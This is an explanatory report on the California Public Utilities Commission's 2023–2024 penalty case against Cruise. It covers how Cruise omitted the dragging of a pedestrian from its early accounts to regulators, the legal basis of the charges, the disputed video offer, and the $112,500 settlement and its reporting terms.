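# The California Public Utilities Commission's penalty case against Cruise, 2023 to 2024

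## The crash and Cruise's duty to report it

In 2023 and 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies that carry passengers, pursued a penalty case against Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company that General Motors had acquired in 2016. The commission accused Cruise of omitting the most serious part of a crash from its account for 15 days, and of later telling the public that it had shared information with regulators proactively. Cruise settled in June 2024 for $112,500, which the commission called the maximum, according to Claims Journal (2024). Critics thought the sum was too small. Fortune (2023) had earlier put the potential penalty at about $1.5 million.

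### The crash

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman stepped into the crosswalk at 5th and Market in downtown San Francisco against a red light and paused in the lane of an oncoming Nissan Sentra with a human driver. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. Much of this detail comes from the Quinn Emanuel report, by a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the commission. The police found that both the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian had violated the vehicle code, and judged the driver "most at fault".

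The Cruise car braked hard but struck the woman and ran over her before it stopped. With her still underneath, it then began a pullover maneuver, an automatic attempt to leave the traffic lane after a collision. The car traveled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before its final stop, according to the *Order of Suspension* (2023), with which the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later took Cruise off the road. Firefighters found the woman pinned beneath the vehicle with multiple traumatic injuries.

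Fortune (2024) reported that the car moved after the crash because its software had classified the crash as a side impact and so began to pull over. Federal prosecutors, who later charged Cruise over its report to the national road-safety regulator, wrote in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the detection system had not registered that a person was under the car. The two accounts are consistent, since a car that had correctly located the woman would have had a reason to stay where it was.

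The penalty case depends on the difference between the Cruise car's two movements. A human driver set off the first collision, so an account that ended at the Cruise car's first stop would mostly describe a hit-and-run. The robotaxi then made the pullover on its own. In the DMV's view, the pullover increased the risk of further injury, may have caused some, and indicated that Cruise's vehicles might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved in an incident. A regulator who heard only about the first movement would have had little reason to examine Cruise's software.

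### Two agencies and two sets of permits

California splits the oversight of robotaxis between two agencies. The DMV decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. Before it permits commercial deployment, it must be satisfied that the technology is designed to detect and respond to road situations lawfully, and that the manufacturer has tested the vehicles and considers them safe. The CPUC regulates passenger service. With certain exceptions, state law defines anyone who transports passengers by motor vehicle for compensation as a charter-party carrier, which needs a CPUC permit whether or not its cars have drivers. A robotaxi company therefore needs approval from both agencies, first from the DMV and then from the CPUC (California Public Utilities Commission, *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares*, 2023).

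The California Public Utilities Commission left vehicle safety to the DMV when it set up its program for paid robotaxi service in Decision 20-11-046, *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020). While that decision was pending, San Francisco's airport and transport agencies from San Francisco and San Diego asked for a "Street Safety" goal and an expert committee to judge whether each applicant's cars drove more safely than a typical human. The commission declined, saying the DMV already handled vehicle safety. San Francisco never accepted such a clear division. When the DMV suspended Cruise, the San Francisco City Attorney said in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) that the two agencies' jurisdiction overlapped, and that the city had asked the commission to impose safety requirements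 before letting the companies expand.

By the summer of 2023 Cruise held three DMV permits: for deployment, testing without a driver and testing with a safety driver aboard. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had also granted it a charter-party carrier permit and authorization to take part in three autonomous-vehicle programs. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) first allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides, but only on select streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Elsewhere in the city, or by day, Cruise could charge for rides with a safety driver, but driverless rides had to be free.

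On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission lifted those limits. Its *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) allowed Cruise to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, with no cap on the number of cars. The city had opposed this, citing 92 unplanned stops by autonomous vehicles, most of them involving Cruise, that callers had reported to 911 between late May and the end of December 2022. It also described cars that had blocked buses, obstructed a fire engine or run over a fire hose, and submitted its own analysis, in which Cruise's cars appeared to have a much higher rate of injury collisions than average human drivers.

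The commission called the stops and the run-ins with firefighters concerning, but considered the evidence too anecdotal to change its conclusion. It also considered the city's injury analysis, which covered six months and an estimated 790,000 miles, too limited to extrapolate from. Cruise had reported five collisions under its driverless deployment permit since June 2022, none with injuries. The commission's reasoning is somewhat awkward because it conceded in the same resolution that its reporting requirements might not give it enough information to evaluate passenger safety problems as they emerged. Commissioner John Reynolds said on the day of the vote that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers. The commission expanded the service knowing that it relied largely on the companies and the DMV for information about the cars' performance.

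The crash at 5th and Market came 53 days later.

### The duty to report

Cruise's duty to report collisions to the commission came from Decision 20-11-046. Ordering Paragraph 7(g), one of the numbered commands at the end of the decision, required companies in the driverless program to "transmit simultaneously to the Commission all reports required by" the DMV's regulations. Its examples include collision reporting, the process in the event of a collision, the plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and the annual reports on disengagements (occasions when the self-driving system gives up control).

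Paragraph 7(g) requires the company to send both agencies, at the same time, whatever the DMV's regulations demand. It contains no collision form of the commission's own, no deadline counted from the time of a crash and no list of facts that a report must include. The same decision separately required quarterly data, including the total number of incidents and the sums paid to people involved, but those totals would not have told the commission what happened to an individual pedestrian. Compliance with 7(g) thus depended on what the DMV required, and the DMV reached its own view of Cruise's conduct first.

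### The DMV's suspension

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately and with no end date. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. The agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, two for each permit. In substance, the DMV considered the vehicles unsafe for public operation, given how one had behaved with a person underneath it, and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

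The second complaint concerned a meeting on 3 October, the day after the crash. According to the DMV, Cruise showed DMV officials and the California Highway Patrol a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not disclose that the car had then moved again to pull over. The DMV learned of this movement from another government agency, asked for the longer footage and received it on 13 October.

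Cruise disputed this, telling reporters that it had shown the DMV the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). The Quinn Emanuel report partly supports Cruise's account. Its investigators concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full 45-second recording in its meetings with officials on 3 October, but that internet problems had probably prevented viewers in three of those meetings from seeing it clearly. A forensic review could not determine which video the DMV saw. The investigators interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, so their account of what appeared on the DMV's screen relies heavily on the memories of people who worked for Cruise.

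Even if the DMV's officials were shown the whole video, nobody from Cruise told them what it showed, which makes the dispute about the video less important. People at Cruise acknowledged that they had not explained the dragging in their first meetings with regulators, even though more than 100 employees had heard about it before those meetings began. The company had planned to let regulators see the dragging in the video for themselves.

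The DMV's suspension automatically suspended Cruise's passenger service, without any further vote by the commission. Under Ordering Paragraph 13 of the 2020 decision, a carrier is removed from the driverless deployment program as soon as the DMV suspends its permit, and cannot return until the DMV reinstates it. Because the commission relies on the DMV to judge whether a car can drive, it cannot keep licensing rides in a car that the DMV has taken off the road. The paragraph refers to the company's "testing permit", although the program depends on the deployment permit, but this made no difference for Cruise because the DMV had suspended both. Cruise's passenger authority was still suspended when the commission approved the settlement the following June, NBC Bay Area reported.

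### The order to show cause

The California Public Utilities Commission opened a case against Cruise for allegedly withholding information, separate from the company's loss of permission to operate. On 1 December 2023, it issued an order to show cause, the *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). Such an order sets out what the agency believes a company did and which laws that may have broken, then requires the company to appear and explain why it should not be penalized. Its claims are still allegations, even where the wording is confident. Cruise had until 18 December to file a verified statement with its facts and legal arguments, and had to send representatives to testify under oath at a hearing on 6 February 2024. If Cruise did not appear, the commission would treat the allegations as admitted.

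Genevieve Shiroma, the commissioner assigned to the matter, and Robert M. Mason III, an administrative law judge, signed the order. An administrative law judge works for an agency rather than a court. At the CPUC, the judge runs a case from day to day, presides over hearings, can question witnesses, and drafts a decision for the commissioners to vote on. Because Cruise now faced possible punishment, the order also barred private communications about the case between the parties and the people who would decide it.

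The commission relied on the DMV's finding to argue that Cruise had breached Ordering Paragraph 7(g). It wrote that the DMV requires companies to disclose completely any incident that may call the safety of their service into question. The DMV had determined that Cruise failed to do so. Because 7(g) obliges a company to give the commission what the DMV's regulations require, the commission reasoned that the same failure "also amounts to a violation" of its order.

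The weak point is the commission's citation for the duty of complete disclosure, section 227.42(b)(5) of Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations. That rule lets the DMV suspend a testing permit over "any act or omission of the manufacturer", or of people working for it, that "the department finds makes the conduct of autonomous vehicle testing on public roads" by that company "an unreasonable risk to the public". It does not mention reports or complete disclosure. The DMV found that Cruise's omission fell under the rule because the company's silence about the pullover hindered the DMV's evaluation of the cars. But finding that an omission made testing too risky is different from finding that Cruise failed to submit a report the regulations required.

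The rule the commission quoted also applied to testing, but the car at 5th and Market had been operating under Cruise's deployment permit, as the California DMV (2023) noted in its companion order suspending the driverless testing permit. The commission attached the DMV's deployment suspension order to its own ruling. In that order, the DMV relied on a different section, 228.20, which allows suspension where a manufacturer "has misrepresented any information related to safety" of its technology. That language would have suited the commission's argument better than the rule it quoted.

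None of this makes the commission's reading unreasonable. Ordering Paragraph 7(g) extends to "the process in the event of a collision", which is wider than a written form, and a duty to keep two agencies equally informed would achieve little if a company could satisfy it by giving both the same incomplete account. Still, the argument takes several steps to connect a meeting at the DMV to a breach of a CPUC order. The commission had a more direct charge that did not depend on the DMV, because Cruise had also telephoned one of the commission's own analysts on 3 October.

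## What Cruise told the commission and why it was charged

### From the phone call to the blog post

The analyst was Ashlyn Kong, who had led the commission's staff work on autonomous vehicles since December 2021. Her main contact at Cruise was Jose Alvarado, who worked in its government affairs team. He texted her at 12:46 a.m. on 3 October, a little over three hours after the crash, to say that there had been an incident and that Cruise was "still gathering all the facts". He telephoned at about 12:30 that afternoon. The Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed with the commission gives these times. For the contents of the call, the commission relied on Kong's sworn statement, *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (2023). Kong recalled Alvarado telling her that after the collision the car had immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance, the contractors in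 Arizona who oversee Cruise's cars. He did not tell her that it had then driven another 20 feet with the woman beneath it.

Each part of that account was partly true. The car did stop, but only for about a twentieth of a second, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* by Carnegie Mellon University safety researcher Koopman (2024). The remote operators did connect, but only after the pullover had begun. People at Cruise had known about the dragging for almost nine hours when Alvarado called. An engineer had described it in the company's internal chat at 3:45 a.m., and a link to the full video had followed at 6:28. Alvarado was working from talking points that left out the dragging.

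On 5 October the commission's enforcement branch sent Cruise a formal data request that asked for video and gave the company 14 days to answer. On 11 October Kong and her colleagues met the DMV, whose staff said they were trying to get a longer video than the one Cruise had shared with them. At the commission licensing staff's monthly meeting with Cruise on 18 October, Kong asked whether there was any more relevant information about the crash. Alvarado said a video would come with the response to the data request, and again did not mention the dragging.

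The commission received the full video on 19 October, the day Cruise's response was due. In *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa* (2023), the analyst who had issued the request confirmed that the video showed the car driving on after the collision. Cruise's written answers described the car pulling out of its lane before its final stop, but did not mention that it had dragged the pedestrian. Commission staff had to learn this, the most important fact about the crash, from the video more than two weeks afterward.

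Cruise then published a blog post on 24 October, the day the DMV suspended its permits. In it, Cruise said that shortly after the incident "our team proactively shared information" with the DMV, the commission and the federal road-safety regulator, "including the full video". Cruise also acknowledged the dragging, which it described as "pulling the individual forward approximately 20 feet". It later took the post down, according to The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*.

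### How the commission counted 15 days

In its order of 1 December, the California Public Utilities Commission counted 15 days from the phone call on 3 October to the meeting on 18 October, when Cruise said it was in the process of providing the full video. Cruise provided the video a day later, so counting to delivery would have given 16 days. The commission did not explain why it stopped at the meeting. The choice affected the penalty, which eventually came to $7,500 for each of the 15 days, as Claims Journal reported.

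The commission complained that Cruise had given an incomplete account on 3 October and left it uncorrected. Thirteen of the 15 days counted fell after the data request, which Cruise answered within the time commission staff had allowed. The Quinn Emanuel investigators noted that Cruise routinely answered such requests on the due date. That would be a good defense to a charge of answering late, but Alvarado could have corrected the account by phone before the documents were due.

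Other agencies had the recording much sooner. The federal regulator received a copy within hours of its meeting with Cruise on 3 October, and San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials watched it that afternoon. The DMV had it by 13 October.

### The two charges

The commission accused Cruise of failing to give it complete information about the crash and of misleading the public about how much the company had cooperated.

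The first charge mainly concerned what Alvarado left out on 3 October. The commission believed the omission had misled it about how severe the incident was and whether Cruise's cars could operate safely after a collision. It treated the omission as a breach of the reporting duty in Ordering Paragraph 7(g) and of Rule 1.1, the general rule against misleading the commission.

The second charge concerned the blog post, especially the word "proactively". The commission called the statement misleading because Cruise claimed to have volunteered information that it had withheld for 15 days, and because it had misled the DMV "and, in turn, the Commission" into thinking that the original video showed the whole incident. The second reason fits the charge poorly, because it concerns the briefings after the crash more than the post. Kong also said that Cruise had shown her no video at all.

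The facts of the second charge were easier to prove, since the words were in print and Cruise had handed over the video only when asked, but the legal basis was weaker. Rule 1.1 protects the commission and its staff, while the blog post addressed the public, and by 24 October the commission had had the full video for five days. In its questions for Cruise, the commission raised Rule 1.1 only about the incomplete account of the crash. It asked whether Cruise should face penalties under several statutes for the public statements, but did not identify a rule that the post had broken.

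### Rule 1.1 and the question of intent

Anyone who does business with the commission agrees under Rule 1.1 not to mislead it or its staff "by an artifice or false statement of fact or law". Under the commission's reading, a company can break this rule by omitting facts that the commission needs to understand an event within its authority. The commission need not prove that the company meant to mislead, even though the word "artifice" ordinarily implies intent.

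For this it cited *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission*. Its order dates the case to 2013, but the court decided it on 16 June 2015, according to Justia's *Pac. Gas & Elec. Co. v. Pub. Util. Comm'n* (2015). The dispute followed the 2010 explosion of a gas pipeline in San Bruno, California, that killed eight people. In October 2012 an employee of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which owned the pipeline, noticed that part of another line was not the type of pipe shown in the company's records. The line's maximum pressure should have been 330 pounds per square inch, not the 365 that the commission had approved based on those records. PG&E told the commission's staff by telephone the following March. In July 2013, just before a holiday weekend, it tried to file a correction titled "Errata", a label for minor errors. The commission imposed penalties of $14.35 million.

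PG&E argued that it had made an honest mistake and that the rule required an intent to mislead. Richman, writing for the court in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2015), rejected this argument. The penalty statute did not contain words such as "willfully" or "knowingly", which the legislature had used elsewhere to require a state of mind. Such penalties exist to enforce rules that protect the public, so the commission did not have to wait for actual harm or prove a guilty motive.

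The decision also supports the commission's way of counting days. The court upheld a count that ran until the July filing, even though staff had heard the substance in March, and rejected PG&E's argument that failing to correct an old error is not a new violation each day. By that standard the commission was lenient with Cruise, because it stopped counting when Cruise promised to send the video.

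The precedent has weak points. Richman found the commission's past readings of the rule so inconsistent that they deserved little deference. In 2002 and 2004, the commission had written that a violation required "purposeful intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". The court upheld the penalty anyway because its own reading of the statute led to the same result. But that statute, section 2107, applies to public utilities, and the court relied on its wording more than on that of Rule 1.1. Cruise was a charter-party carrier, subject to separate penalty provisions, so it could have argued that the court's reasoning did not apply to it. Instead, at a hearing in February 2024, it conceded that good faith was irrelevant to whether it had violated Rule 1.1, according to SFMTA's *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024).

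### Whether Cruise offered the video

Alvarado and Kong gave different accounts of the 3 October call. Alvarado told the Quinn Emanuel investigators that he had offered to play the full 45-second video and warned that it could be difficult to watch. He said Kong declined and mainly wanted to know whether there had been a passenger in the car. Kong swore that he neither showed her any footage nor offered to.

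Kong made her statement under penalty of perjury on 8 November 2023, five weeks after the call. Dilgassa swore the same day to having received no offer of footage either, but had dealt with Cruise only through the data request and so could not say what was discussed on the call.

Cruise's internal messages partly support Alvarado's version. On 10 October a company lawyer asked for confirmation that Cruise had shared its screen with the commission. Prashanthi Raman, Cruise's vice president of global government affairs, replied that "we offered but did not screen share" because the analyst "did not request" it. On 24 October Raman asked Alvarado whether Cruise had proactively shared the video with the commission. He answered, "No, we didn't share, but we did offer."

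The earlier message is more valuable because Raman wrote it two weeks before the DMV's suspension, when nobody at Cruise had much reason to invent an offer. That timing makes it less likely that Alvarado came up with the story later to defend himself. Still, the message is secondhand, and saying that an analyst "did not request" a video is not quite the same as saying the analyst turned it down. Two weeks later, Raman could not remember whether Cruise had shared the video. Alvarado may also have said something that he considered an offer and Kong did not.

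The investigators became more confident as their report went on. In the section on the commission, they wrote that Alvarado's recollection had "some corroboration", but in their conclusions they wrote that Cruise's evidence indicated that the company had offered the video and the commission had declined it. They had not interviewed Kong. The evidentiary hearing set for 6 February 2024 could have tested both versions, but the judge put it on hold and held a hearing on Cruise's settlement offer instead, as Local News Matters reported. The case then settled without resolving the conflict.

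Neither charge depends on whether Alvarado offered Kong the video. Even if he did, he described the crash without mentioning the dragging and left Kong to find out about it by accepting the offer. The message that helps Cruise most on the first charge also hurts it on the second, because in it the employee who had handled the matter wrote that Cruise had not shared the full video proactively, on the same day that Cruise told the public it had.

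### The Quinn Emanuel investigation

Quinn Emanuel took on the investigation on 25 October 2023, the day after the DMV suspended Cruise. Cruise gave the firm unlimited access to staff and records. The firm interviewed Cruise's employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It interviewed no regulators, which it acknowledged as a limitation.

The investigators criticized Cruise for poor leadership, bad judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Executives had concentrated on correcting early news stories that blamed the robotaxi and left out the hit-and-run driver, even though the dragging was described as "the biggest issue" in notes from a meeting to prepare for one of the 3 October briefings. The investigators concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to deceive, given Cruise's plan to show officials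 the full video. They also thought it implausible that the company would send the recording to one regulator while hiding it from another. They reached these conclusions despite some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

The explanation that Cruise planned to rely on the video is weakest for the commission, because Kong got only a telephone call. Unless Alvarado made the offer he remembered, the talking points were all Cruise disclosed to her that day. The disputed offer therefore matters a good deal in judging whether Cruise acted in good faith, even though it could not have defeated the charge.

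In February 2024, San Francisco's transportation agency, the SFMTA, objected to the commission's relying on Cruise's report, saying that neither the report nor the engineering study attached to it gave an accurate or complete account. The agency asked the commission to gather more evidence of its own before approving any settlement. Its comments give few examples of errors, which weakens them, although the fire department rejected any suggestion that its public statements about the rescue had been inaccurate. The commission did not order the independent investigation the city wanted, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

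The city's strongest objection concerns Cruise's meeting with city officials on 3 October. The investigators had cited the meeting as a sign of good faith, but their own account of it casts doubt on that. The full video played without trouble, but Cruise's staff did not bring up the dragging. A fire department official noticed the car move again and asked about it. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the full video, and one of them recalled thinking "what the hell, why is the car moving again". The colleagues who had argued beforehand for showing it did not know that it showed the dragging, so they can hardly have meant to disclose it.

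Koopman's study is independent of Cruise but adds no new witnesses or data, since Koopman worked from the law firm's report and the partly redacted engineering study. Koopman advised readers to assume that both were "crafted to present the most favorable picture possible" in support of Cruise's effort to regain trust. The study gives reasons for that caution. The investigators wrote that a paralegal working with little oversight was responsible for an incomplete report to the federal regulator, yet they also recorded that Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director had approved a draft that left out the dragging. They also wrote that no Cruise employee had accessed certain data about the dragging before the early hours of 3 October. Koopman pointed out that the remote assistance staff were contractors, so the statement could be true even though people working for Cruise had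 seen the dragging as it happened.

Quinn Emanuel's position also gave reason for doubt. Local News Matters reported that the firm had represented General Motors in other matters. Cruise waived legal privilege over the report and over some of its in-house lawyers' messages, but not over its communications with Quinn Emanuel, so outsiders could not see how the two had discussed the findings.

These doubts apply most to the report's conclusion about intent, which deserves less weight because it favors the client and draws heavily on interviews with people whose conduct was in question. The findings about who knew of the dragging, and when, are fairly reliable, since a company has little reason to pay for false evidence of its own failings.

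### What good faith could change

Under the commission's reading of Rule 1.1, even proof of good faith would not have cleared Cruise. The rule protects the commission's ability to act on what companies tell it, and an analyst who hears an incomplete account lacks the same facts whether the caller is lying or reading from bad talking points. In a 2001 decision about the telephone company Sprint PCS, which Richman quoted, the commission had also reasoned that companies would have little reason to be careful if they could escape liability by claiming that an omission was innocent. Intent instead affected "how much weight to assign to any penalty".

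California law takes the same approach to the penalties for public utilities at issue in the PG&E case. The commission must consider the company's good faith, the size of its business and the gravity of the violation when it sets the amount. A company that misjudged how to brief its regulator may need a smaller penalty to change its behavior than one that planned a deception. The Quinn Emanuel report could therefore help Cruise argue for a lower sum, but its value was limited because failing to find proof of deceit does not prove that the company was honest.

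On 5 January 2024, before the investigators had finished, Cruise asked the commission to let it settle the case. In that filing, Cruise (2024) acknowledged that its representatives' actions had "raised concerns about whether" it had given the commission accurate, complete and timely information. It did not say whether those concerns were justified or mention Alvarado's offer.

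## How a $75,000 offer became a $112,500 settlement

### The January offer

Cruise had until 18 December to answer the order to show cause. It emailed to ask for more time, and Mason gave it until 12 January, according to the CPUC's *Monthly Activity Report* (2024). A week before the new deadline, Cruise offered to pay $75,000 into the state's General Fund and send the commission more information about crashes and stranded cars. It would also hand over copies of the answers it was giving the DMV to try to get its permits back. In return, the commission would close the case. The money was due within ten days of approval "without modification", so Cruise had not promised to pay if the commission changed the terms.

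Cruise also asked the commission to postpone the hearing and let it enter mediation with the staff who license passenger carriers and enforce the rules on them. It argued that the commission had long favored settlements because they save the cost of litigation, and cited a 2006 commission resolution encouraging wider use of mediation. Cruise added that nine employees, including senior people in its legal and government affairs teams, had left after an initial review of its response to the crash. The chief executive and chief product officer had also left.

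Cruise was the only party to the case. Commission staff had supplied the evidence against it but were not parties themselves, so Mason refused mediation on 12 January. In the CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), he wrote that Cruise would in effect be "negotiating against and with itself". He cited the same 2006 resolution that Cruise had relied on, which describes mediation as a way to resolve a dispute between two or more persons.

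The reasoning is sound, but it put Mason in the awkward position of both pressing Cruise for better terms and deciding whether to approve them. Cruise had proposed to bargain with staff who knew the facts and would have to supervise the company afterward, but Mason had ruled that out.

In the same ruling, Judge Mason told Cruise to file a formal motion by 30 January, attach the Quinn Emanuel report and explain how it had arrived at $75,000. He also asked why Cruise should not pay a higher amount "such as $112,500", which was $7,500 for each of the 15 days, or some other sum under the penalty statutes for public utilities. The judge had therefore suggested the eventual settlement amount more than five months before the final decision. He invited commission staff to attend the 6 February hearing, which would now be about the settlement, and to comment on the reporting that Cruise proposed.

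### How Cruise defended $75,000

Cruise's offer came to $5,000 for each of the 15 days, and The Drive later described the final rate as an increase from that amount. In its filings before the hearing, Cruise emphasized how much it had already lost. Local News Matters reported that Cruise expressed regret for the crash and for its failure to "affirmatively tell" the commission about the pullover and the dragging. Cruise said the "reckoning" had been "swift and extensive" and that it had stopped operating throughout the United States, parted with many senior leaders and laid off hundreds of employees and contractors. It also presented the Quinn Emanuel report, delivered on 24 January, as the work of independent investigators.

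These are reasons for leniency, but not for choosing $5,000 a day over $2,000 or $7,000. Most of Cruise's losses also had little to do with the commission's case. The DMV had suspended the company's permits partly because of how the car had behaved. If the commission had lowered Cruise's penalty because of those losses, a company in more trouble with one regulator would owe less for misleading another.

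### The hearing of 6 February

Mason questioned Cruise's representatives for about an hour. He had them confirm that the company should have told regulators about the dragging without waiting for them to notice it, and that its failure to do so raised a problem under Rule 1.1. Under questioning, John Potter, a Quinn Emanuel lawyer, then said that the "us versus them" attitude toward regulators had "permeated" all ranks of Cruise. Mason said the company's conduct reminded him of Eddie Haskell, a character in the television comedy *Leave It to Beaver* who misled people with half-truths and a wide smile. KION described the judge as exasperated by Cruise's mixed messages.

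The reporting offer did not fare much better. The commission could already get the same information by asking for it, so Cruise seemed to be giving up very little. Craig Glidden, Cruise's president, replied that sending the data without waiting for a request was "proactive," a word that also appeared in a blog post the commission had charged Cruise over. Mason did not appear impressed, according to Local News Matters.

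Glidden's argument was stronger than its reception suggests. A regulator can ask only about things it has some reason to suspect. Kong had asked Cruise on 18 October whether there was anything more to know about the crash, and still did not hear about the dragging. The offer would also have filled a gap in the state's rules, because the DMV required its standard collision form for cars a company was testing but not for cars operating under a deployment permit, such as the one at 5th and Market.

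When the questioning turned to the settlement amount, Mason saw no clear reason to accept less than the $112,500 he had named in January. Glidden immediately offered that sum, "in order to put this matter behind us". Cruise raised its offer by half and asked for nothing in return, which suggests the extra $37,500 mattered much less to it than ending the case.

The commission's rules provide for this kind of bargaining at a later stage, after the commission has rejected a settlement. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 20 § 12.4*, it can then hold hearings on the underlying issues, give the parties time to renegotiate, or propose terms it would accept. Mason got the payment he had suggested without having to reject a settlement.

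Mason was more skeptical of Cruise's claim that a settlement would spare everyone long and costly litigation. "I think the facts are pretty much straightforward," he said. Glidden answered that they were straightforward largely because Cruise had investigated itself, and asked for some credit. Mason ended the hearing without saying when he would rule. The Local News Matters reporter, a former litigator, thought he seemed inclined to reject the offer, at least on the terms Cruise had proposed so far.

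### San Francisco's objections

On 29 February the city's transportation agency, the SFMTA, asked the commission not to approve the settlement as submitted. The agency did not oppose settling altogether and called Cruise's proposal a possible starting point, but it wanted the commission either to gather more information and change the terms or to hold the evidentiary hearing it had postponed. Its complaints were mostly about what the commission and the public would learn from the case, and it did not argue that $112,500 was too little.

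The SFMTA distrusted the reports that Cruise had commissioned. It also thought that the commission should develop its own account of the crash, because a better understanding could help prevent similar crashes involving other companies. Citing Mason's remark about the facts, it argued that if the case was as simple as he believed, a hearing would not be expensive or slow.

The settlement's text was also out of date. Cruise had written it before the Quinn Emanuel report existed and before Glidden raised the payment, so it still referred to a forthcoming investigation and a payment of $75,000. It contained no account of the crash or of what Cruise had told regulators about it. It also did not settle whether Cruise had broken Rule 1.1 or Ordering Paragraph 7(g), which the commission had opened the case to decide. Cruise had conceded more in its later filings and at the hearing, so the city was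 largely asking it to add those concessions to the agreement. Cruise may still have had reason to hesitate, because federal prosecutors, who later charged the company, could have used a signed admission.

The SFMTA objected that Cruise had promised written reports but said nothing about recordings. The agency argued that complete video and audio are the best source of information about most driverless crashes and let officials check what a company has told them. It wanted the settlement to set standards for giving the commission complete and accurate recordings, and suggested that the commission also specify when and how Cruise should share its data.

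The October crash strongly supports the city on this point. Cruise was offering the commission copies of the collision reports it sent to the federal road-safety regulator, but its federal report on this crash had left out the dragging. If the offer had been in force in 2023, the commission would have received another incomplete account. Commission staff had learned of the dragging only from the video. Additional reports would do little to address the commission's complaint that Cruise had left out the most important fact.

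The SFMTA also noted that the terms did not give the public access to the new reports. The commission had found the city's evidence against Cruise's expansion in 2023 too thin, and regular data on stranded cars would have helped the city make a better case the next time.

### The decision of 20 June

Cruise replied to the city on 6 March. The Drive reports that the settlement was finalized that day, but the commission had not yet approved it. The CPUC staff's case summary lists only a reply to San Francisco in March, followed by a decision on 20 June that accepted Cruise's "modified settlement". The payment had risen to $112,500. The reporting terms The Drive listed in June closely resemble those Cruise had proposed in January.

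Under Rule 12.1(d), the commission can approve a settlement only if its terms are lawful, serve the public interest and are reasonable given everything in the case file. Rule 12.1 (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 20 § 12.1*) also allows a settlement that some parties have not joined, but it requires a motion with enough factual and legal explanation for the commission to understand the terms. The test matters more when only one party has written the agreement, as happened here, because there is no opponent whose consent would be some evidence that the terms are fair.

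There was little doubt that the payment was consistent with the law, since $7,500 a day was the maximum rate under the statute Mason had cited. SFist quoted him as saying that approving the settlement would let staff "devote their resources to Cruise's regulatory oversight" and avoid "potentially protracted litigation".

This is hard to reconcile with Mason's statement in February that he doubted litigation would be protracted. The facts had not become more complicated since then. He may have been thinking of appeals, since a short hearing can still lead to a long court dispute. PG&E's challenge to its Rule 1.1 penalty, for example, ended almost two years after the filing that led to the penalty. But Cruise had less to dispute than PG&E because it had already conceded that it should have disclosed the dragging and that good faith was no defense.

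The city's request for a fuller record also failed, and the commission relied on the investigation Cruise had paid for, SFist reported. None of the terms that The Drive and Claims Journal described in June dealt with video or public access. The larger payment was the only visible improvement on the January text, and Glidden had agreed to it three weeks before the city filed its objections.

San Francisco had also asked the commission in September 2023 to reconsider the resolutions that let Cruise and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, expand. The commission rejected the request about Waymo that November, but in June 2024 it had still not ruled on the one about Cruise.

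Mason approved the settlement in a presiding officer's decision, a ruling by the official who hears a case, so it did not need a vote by the five commissioners. Such a ruling becomes the commission's own if nobody appeals or requests a review within 30 days of its mailing, as the CPUC (2026) explained in a letter about another case. On 20 June, all five commissioners voted for a separate decision in the same docket, D.24-06-015, according to the CPUC's *Results of Commission Meeting* (2024). That decision only extended the deadline for the wider proceeding on ride-hailing and autonomous vehicles to the end of the year. One reason was that Cruise's settlement motion was still pending, according to MLex's *California extends deadline for rideshare rulemaking, citing Cruise incident* (2024).

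### What Cruise had to report

Under the terms it had drafted in January, Cruise would send the commission:

- its federal collision reports for crashes in California, at the same time as it sent them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration
- a report modeled on the DMV's collision form whenever a car operating under a deployment permit was in a crash that caused property damage, injury or death
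- a monthly report on cars that had entered a "minimal risk condition" and obstructed traffic or stopped near a rail crossing, if field staff had to retrieve them
- its answers to the DMV's questions about reinstating its permits, at the same time as the DMV received them.

A minimal risk condition is a fallback state that a driverless car enters when its driving system fails or has another problem. The car typically stops, which may be safe for its passengers but can inconvenience or endanger other people if it stops in front of a fire engine. For each stop on the monthly list, Cruise would give the location, the duration, and the times when staff set out, arrived and removed the car. It would also report whether police or other emergency workers got involved and how any passengers completed their trip. Those details closely match the problems San Francisco had described in 2023.

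Under Cruise's own wording, the monthly list covered only minimal risk conditions in which someone had to physically retrieve the car. The car also had to have at least partly blocked a travel, bike or transit lane, or stopped within 200 feet of the rails at a crossing. If a car held up a bus for ten minutes and then drove away by itself, Cruise could leave the incident off the list. The Drive's summary makes the requirement sound broader, suggesting that Cruise had to report every minimal risk condition that hindered traffic.

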